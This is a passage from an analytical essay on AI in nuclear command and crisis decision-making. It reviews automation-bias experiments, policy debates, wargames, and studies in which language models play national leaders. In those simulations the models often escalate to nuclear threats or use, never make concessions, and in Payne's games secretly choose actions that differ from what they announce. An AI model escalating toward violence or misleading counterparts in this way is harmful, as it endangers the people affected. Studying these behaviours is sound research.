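Kahn and colleagues distinguished between following correct AI advice and following wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 earlier survey participants aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in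 about 45% of trials.

The difference between the groups suggests that training helps, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the researchers surveyed the cadets three years after the civilians and the cadets may have differed in other ways. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. And behavior in an online task for bonus course points is weak evidence of how a commander would act if he or she believed missiles were on their way.

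Other research on automation bias is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of it when a machine was consistently very accurate, which is the danger in the base-rate example. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the machine's advice. Warning officers are experts with strong reason to check, but they can practice for a nuclear attack only in exercises.

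Evidence from recent combat is disputed. Messmer cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, had a high error rate and that its operators lacked time to check its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender in Gaza to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept, which would make the problem more one of policy than of automation bias. In the 2026 war against Iran, the American military reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. The faster pace leaves less time for checking, but it does not show that officers accepted bad advice.

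### Mineiro and Scharre on AI in NC3

Mineiro and Scharre debated whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3. Mineiro supported using it almost everywhere except to release weapons automatically. She argued that it saved time and could help planners run wargames and exercises, and that the military already used it to process data from missile-warning sensors.

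That last point is disputed. Shanahan wrote later in 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a report on the debate, describes nuclear command and control as having "remained off-limits" to the military's AI experiments. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Mineiro used a broad legal definition of AI, counting software that helps design computer chips. Lin adds that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for nuclear command.

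Scharre argued that AI is far too unreliable for a command system that cannot tolerate any failures. An adversary could deceive the software with false signals or corrupt its training data. Above all, it has no record of nuclear wars to learn from. A system might work well for years in peacetime, earn its operators' trust, and fail in the first real crisis.

Christopher Andrews of the National Defense University replied that people have a poor record too. Scharre had mentioned that in 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and unknowingly flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Scharre accepted that simple automated checks could help with such errors. But he pointed out that self-driving cars became safer by practicing on real roads and having accidents, which is impossible for nuclear command.

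By the end of the debate, Mineiro and Scharre disagreed less than the motion suggested. Mineiro said AI becomes less suitable as the process nears the decision to launch. Scharre accepted it for well-defined tasks with plenty of data, such as recognizing a mobile missile launcher in an image, but opposed using it to predict a surprise attack. Their arguments apply to different parts of early warning. Physics determines where a missile will land, and engineers can check the software that calculates this against test flights. No comparable data exist for judging whether an unexpected launch is the start of a war.

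### Whether AI still fails at novelty

Current AI systems regularly solve problems that do not appear in their training data, so Scharre's claim in the debate that "humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't" is no longer true as a general statement. Kimball reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, which consists largely of new problems.

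Scharre's narrower point about reliability is more convincing. A president could not test a warning of attack before relying on it, the way researchers can test an AI's answer to a new problem. Messmer expects a system trained on other crises to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, because each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, but data from nuclear crises are still scarce.

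Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to the subject in June with *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, which reported that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the military was making some progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. These priorities do not show whether the technology can handle a new kind of crisis.

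### Nuclear posture and systems outside NC3

Lin argues that the risk of AI in nuclear command depends on a country's nuclear posture, meaning its weapons, command arrangements and plans for using them. A false alarm is most dangerous when a country has missiles in vulnerable silos and plans to launch them on warning of an attack. If it gave up those missiles, or could rely on submarines to retaliate later, its leaders could wait to see whether the alarm was real. The Petrov case supports this view. If Soviet plans did require nuclear explosions before a launch, they protected against a false alarm regardless of one officer's judgment. By the same reasoning, the same AI warning software would become more dangerous if China moved to launch on warning.

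Lin also lists conditions that make a use of AI safer, including low stakes, time for people to review the output, a clear way to check whether it is right, and a way to limit the damage if it is wrong. Predicting when a part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while advising a president during a suspected attack meets almost none. Lin thinks AI might help prevent unauthorized use by flagging warning signs in the records of people who handle nuclear weapons or helping confirm their identity before they enter a site. This would supplement the coded locks, though a false accusation could remove a reliable officer.

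Shanahan is more concerned about software that nobody thinks of as nuclear. An AI model might misread a satellite image, an analyst might use a chatbot to summarize the result, and the summary might reach the president with no mention of the model or the chatbot. Leaders could then think that several sources agree when all of them repeat one error. Shanahan also warns that adversaries could fabricate statements by political or military leaders, in which case the deep fakes that Rodgers mentions would play a direct part in a nuclear crisis. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

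The Pentagon's plans make it hard to keep these systems apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a strategy to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to help interpret the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. Shanahan has no documented case of an error spreading from ordinary software into a nuclear decision, so his argument is a reasoned warning. But such an error would be hard to document if the people involved did not know AI had contributed.

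### The limits of the Biden-Xi statement

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The idea has broad support. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how conflicts escalate, but warns against reducing human involvement in launch decisions. Kimball, who is much more worried about military AI, calls the principle "necessary" but "insufficient".

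The statement is nonbinding and covers only the decision, not the information behind it. Lin imagines a fully automated system that collects sensor data, interprets it and gives the president a confident recommendation to launch. A human would still make the decision, so the system would comply with the statement. But the president would have no independent information to check the recommendation against, and automation bias would make it harder to reject. The Patriot crews were also nominally in control when they shot down friendly aircraft.

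American policy goes further on paper. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Lin quotes, promised human involvement in every task essential to a president's decision on nuclear use, including providing the information for it. That seems to cover early warning, but a person can take part at every step and still accept the software's output. A stronger commitment would have to ensure that officers can see the original sensor data, that at least one source does not pass through the same software, and that they have time to compare the two. Kimball also calls for nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Leaders might still trust a false alarm at first, but they would have more time to discover the mistake before acting.

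## Escalation from conventional war: evidence from wargames and AI simulations

The path to nuclear use that Rodgers discusses most is escalation from a conventional war. AI could make this escalation more likely if leaders misjudged a rival's automated forces, or if software advised them to escalate. Nuclear powers have never fought a full-scale war with each other, so most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which people or AI models make decisions for states in an invented crisis.

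### Human players and a rival's unknown AI

In early 2023 the CSIS Futures Lab ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias reported the results in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The players advised Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had second-strike forces. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for one intelligence estimate. One group knew how much AI Purple used in its military and government, while the other knew only that Purple had AI.

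Purple followed a script that escalated the conflict regardless of what the players did. After an opening crisis, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green advisers. In the last round, it attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The players chose responses and rated from 1 to 6 how likely these were to cause nuclear escalation.

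The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the nuclear risk. But in the last round, the players who knew less about Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", a strategy some analysts attribute to Russia, though they stayed below the nuclear threshold. In the opening crisis, options for mid-level pressure had also made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% in the other group.

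The discussions suggest how misperception could arise. Both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, though they worried that its automated warning systems might wrongly flag it as preparation for war. The less informed players also wanted surveillance to find out how Purple used AI, which gave them another reason to do something provocative. Some feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms giving advice based on old data. CSIS warns of a new kind of inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests a rival's forces to learn what the rival's software can do.

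With about 15 players in each group, a standard statistical test would reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation, so the finding of no difference in perceived nuclear risk is weak evidence that none exists. The one significant result is also shaky, because the report describes at least six comparisons. If these were independent and AI made no difference, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Both groups also faced a rival with AI, so the games cannot show whether a crisis is more dangerous with AI than without it.

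### Whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible

A government might also try to exploit its rivals' fear of its machines. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear threats to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, which puts pressure on the other to do so. A leader who gave a computer control over a nuclear launch would be doing something similar. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system gave a computer part of that control. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

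In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the idea by asking British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Respondents first read that President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Respondents estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should use missiles or strike aircraft anyway.

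In a survey of 800 members of the public, respondents estimated the chance of nuclear use to be about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing the line when faced with the automated threat, compared with 11% for the non-automated one. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, the researchers removed a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

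The 117 MPs did not find the automated threat more credible. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the non-automated one. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. In the podcast *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discussed how automation could make threats more credible, but the MPs' answers better support the claim that it could make them more effective.

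In the automated version, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find this hard to prove, and an opponent who suspected a bluff would have less reason to back down.

A threat that deters better can still make nuclear use more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that NATO crosses the line and a 40% chance that Putin launches if it does, which makes the overall chance of nuclear use 20%. If automation reduces the chance of a crossing by 9 points, to 41%, but raises the chance of a launch afterward to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 37%. Automation would lower the risk only if the chance of a launch after a crossing stayed below about 49%. Apart from the 9 points, these numbers are invented, and they leave out launches caused by false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but their results suggest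 that one could tempt an aggressor in a conventional war.

### AI models as national leaders

Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that AI models already advise human strategists. That makes it useful to know what the models recommend in a crisis.

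In an early set of experiments, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had large language models, the technology behind chatbots, act as the leaders of invented countries. The team included Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University. The crises resembled Russia's invasion of Ukraine or China's threat to Taiwan, according to Hirsh (2025) in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Most of the five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat) escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base's explanation for one full nuclear attack was "I just want to have peace in the world." Its developer had not trained that version to follow human preferences, so it was a poor guide even to the chatbots of its time,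 and all five models are now obsolete.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne varied the crisis and the opponent, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

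Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic weapons threaten an enemy's homeland. Gemini chose all-out strategic war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that randomly replaced some actions with more extreme ones to represent accidents. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

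The study's best-known figure, 95%, is easy to misread. Peters writes that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulated conflicts, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats. Payne's paper gives 95% both for games with nuclear signalling by both sides and for games with tactical nuclear use. Both figures can be correct, because 95% is 20 games out of 21. But the count of tactical use seems to include every action above a certain level, and some of the higher levels are threats of a strategic strike. Nuclear weapons may therefore have exploded in a smaller share of games.

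GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that the model's safety training discourages escalation only until the pressure becomes strong enough. If so, testing a model in calm conditions may not show how it would behave in a war. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

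### How much the rules of the game matter

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Concessions therefore did little to help a model win.

League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) gives evidence that such incentives matter. In its simulations, AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war and carried out no demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave Red an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

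League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They contrast their result with an explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data full of writing on deterrence and coercion.

Payne's games suggest that the choice of model also affects escalation. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, even though the game gave them an incentive to escalate. Claude and Gemini, playing the same scenario under the same rules, reached strategic nuclear threats in a game that lasted 16 turns.

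### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The CSIS Futures Lab and the company Scale AI ran a much larger test and announced the results on December 3, 2026. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Rodgers is not an author of the paper. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model advised and whether the text said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option. They asked every question five times.

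Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. Two Chinese models had the lowest rate (ERNIE) and the highest (GLM). Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The country affected the rate more than the added text did. Averaged across models, the rate was 31% when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. The added text significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

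The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same question could therefore get different advice, with only one advised to make a nuclear threat. But Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

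GPT-5.2 produced very different results in this test and Payne's, partly because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 48% of games would include nuclear use. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, and the figure could be higher because one side's escalation gives the other a reason to respond. A model that looks safe when asked one question may therefore still be dangerous as an adviser throughout a long war.

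The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether 8% or 23% is high. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear work. According to Payne, an earlier study by Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But according to Jensen and colleagues, that game had no nuclear options.

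OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than those Payne tested and those in the benchmark (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), so the percentages are already out of date. Only testing would show whether the newer models escalate more or less.

### Whether simulations can help leaders avoid escalation

Peters wants American planners to use AI to predict how an adversary would react to an attack. In his hypothetical example, a model estimates China's response to a conventional attack on its naval base on Hainan island. It gives a 68% chance of large conventional strikes on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the estimate as one input among several. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people, it would be irresponsible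 not to use it.

It is hard to test whether an AI model can accurately estimate the risk of nuclear retaliation. A researcher would need about 85 comparable crises to tell a true 10% chance from a true 20% chance with the usual standards of statistical confidence. There has never been a nuclear strike in a crisis between nuclear powers. Running the model more times wouldn't help, because this would only measure how much its answers vary.

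Leo Keay makes a more modest proposal in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the UK Project on Nuclear Issues (UK PONI), a network at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. Keay argues that simulations should explore possible routes to escalation instead of predicting which one leaders will take. Keay gives a model material on military doctrine, past crises and wargames, then runs scenarios hundreds of times under different conditions. The scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035.

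In Keay's simulations, a country usually uses nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose a regional war, not when its survival is at stake. Nuclear use often stays limited, and the most common endings are stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage. Keay says tabletop exercises with people supported the conclusion about first use, but this agreement is weaker evidence because he also built lessons from such exercises into the simulations. The essay gives no rates or error estimates, so readers cannot tell how strong the patterns are.

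Some objections to using simulations for prediction don't apply to using them for exploration. If a simulation shows that an attack on a radar might look like preparation for a nuclear strike, planners can check the reasoning themselves, even if the model escalates too often. Models' answers can also reflect a country's policies to some extent. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues found that a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But the pledge is public information, and a leader might abandon it in a war.

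A model that escalates too readily is less useful for finding ways out of a crisis. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended with concessions on both sides, including a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Payne's models never chose a concession, so a planner who relied on them could miss that kind of bargain. The lists of options may be part of the problem. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers in the follow-up test, the models did so in 12 of 64 responses about escalation. Across the whole test, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

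Games with human players have a similar weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could hack their opponent's NC3 launched a nuclear attack. Real leaders have gone through many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, although few can have believed they had such an advantage. League and Dawson point out that games put more pressure on players to act than reality does, and players don't suffer the consequences of a nuclear war they start.

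Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers the possibility that leaders have been lucky, and that the taboo against nuclear use would break under enough pressure. Wargames cannot settle this, because neither the people nor the models in them have anything to fear. Wargames are better suited to testing how advice affects decisions. Researchers could give some officials a model that often recommends nuclear threats, give others no model, and compare what they choose. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models interact, which would also show whether the automation bias found in identifying aircraft affects decisions about when to escalate.
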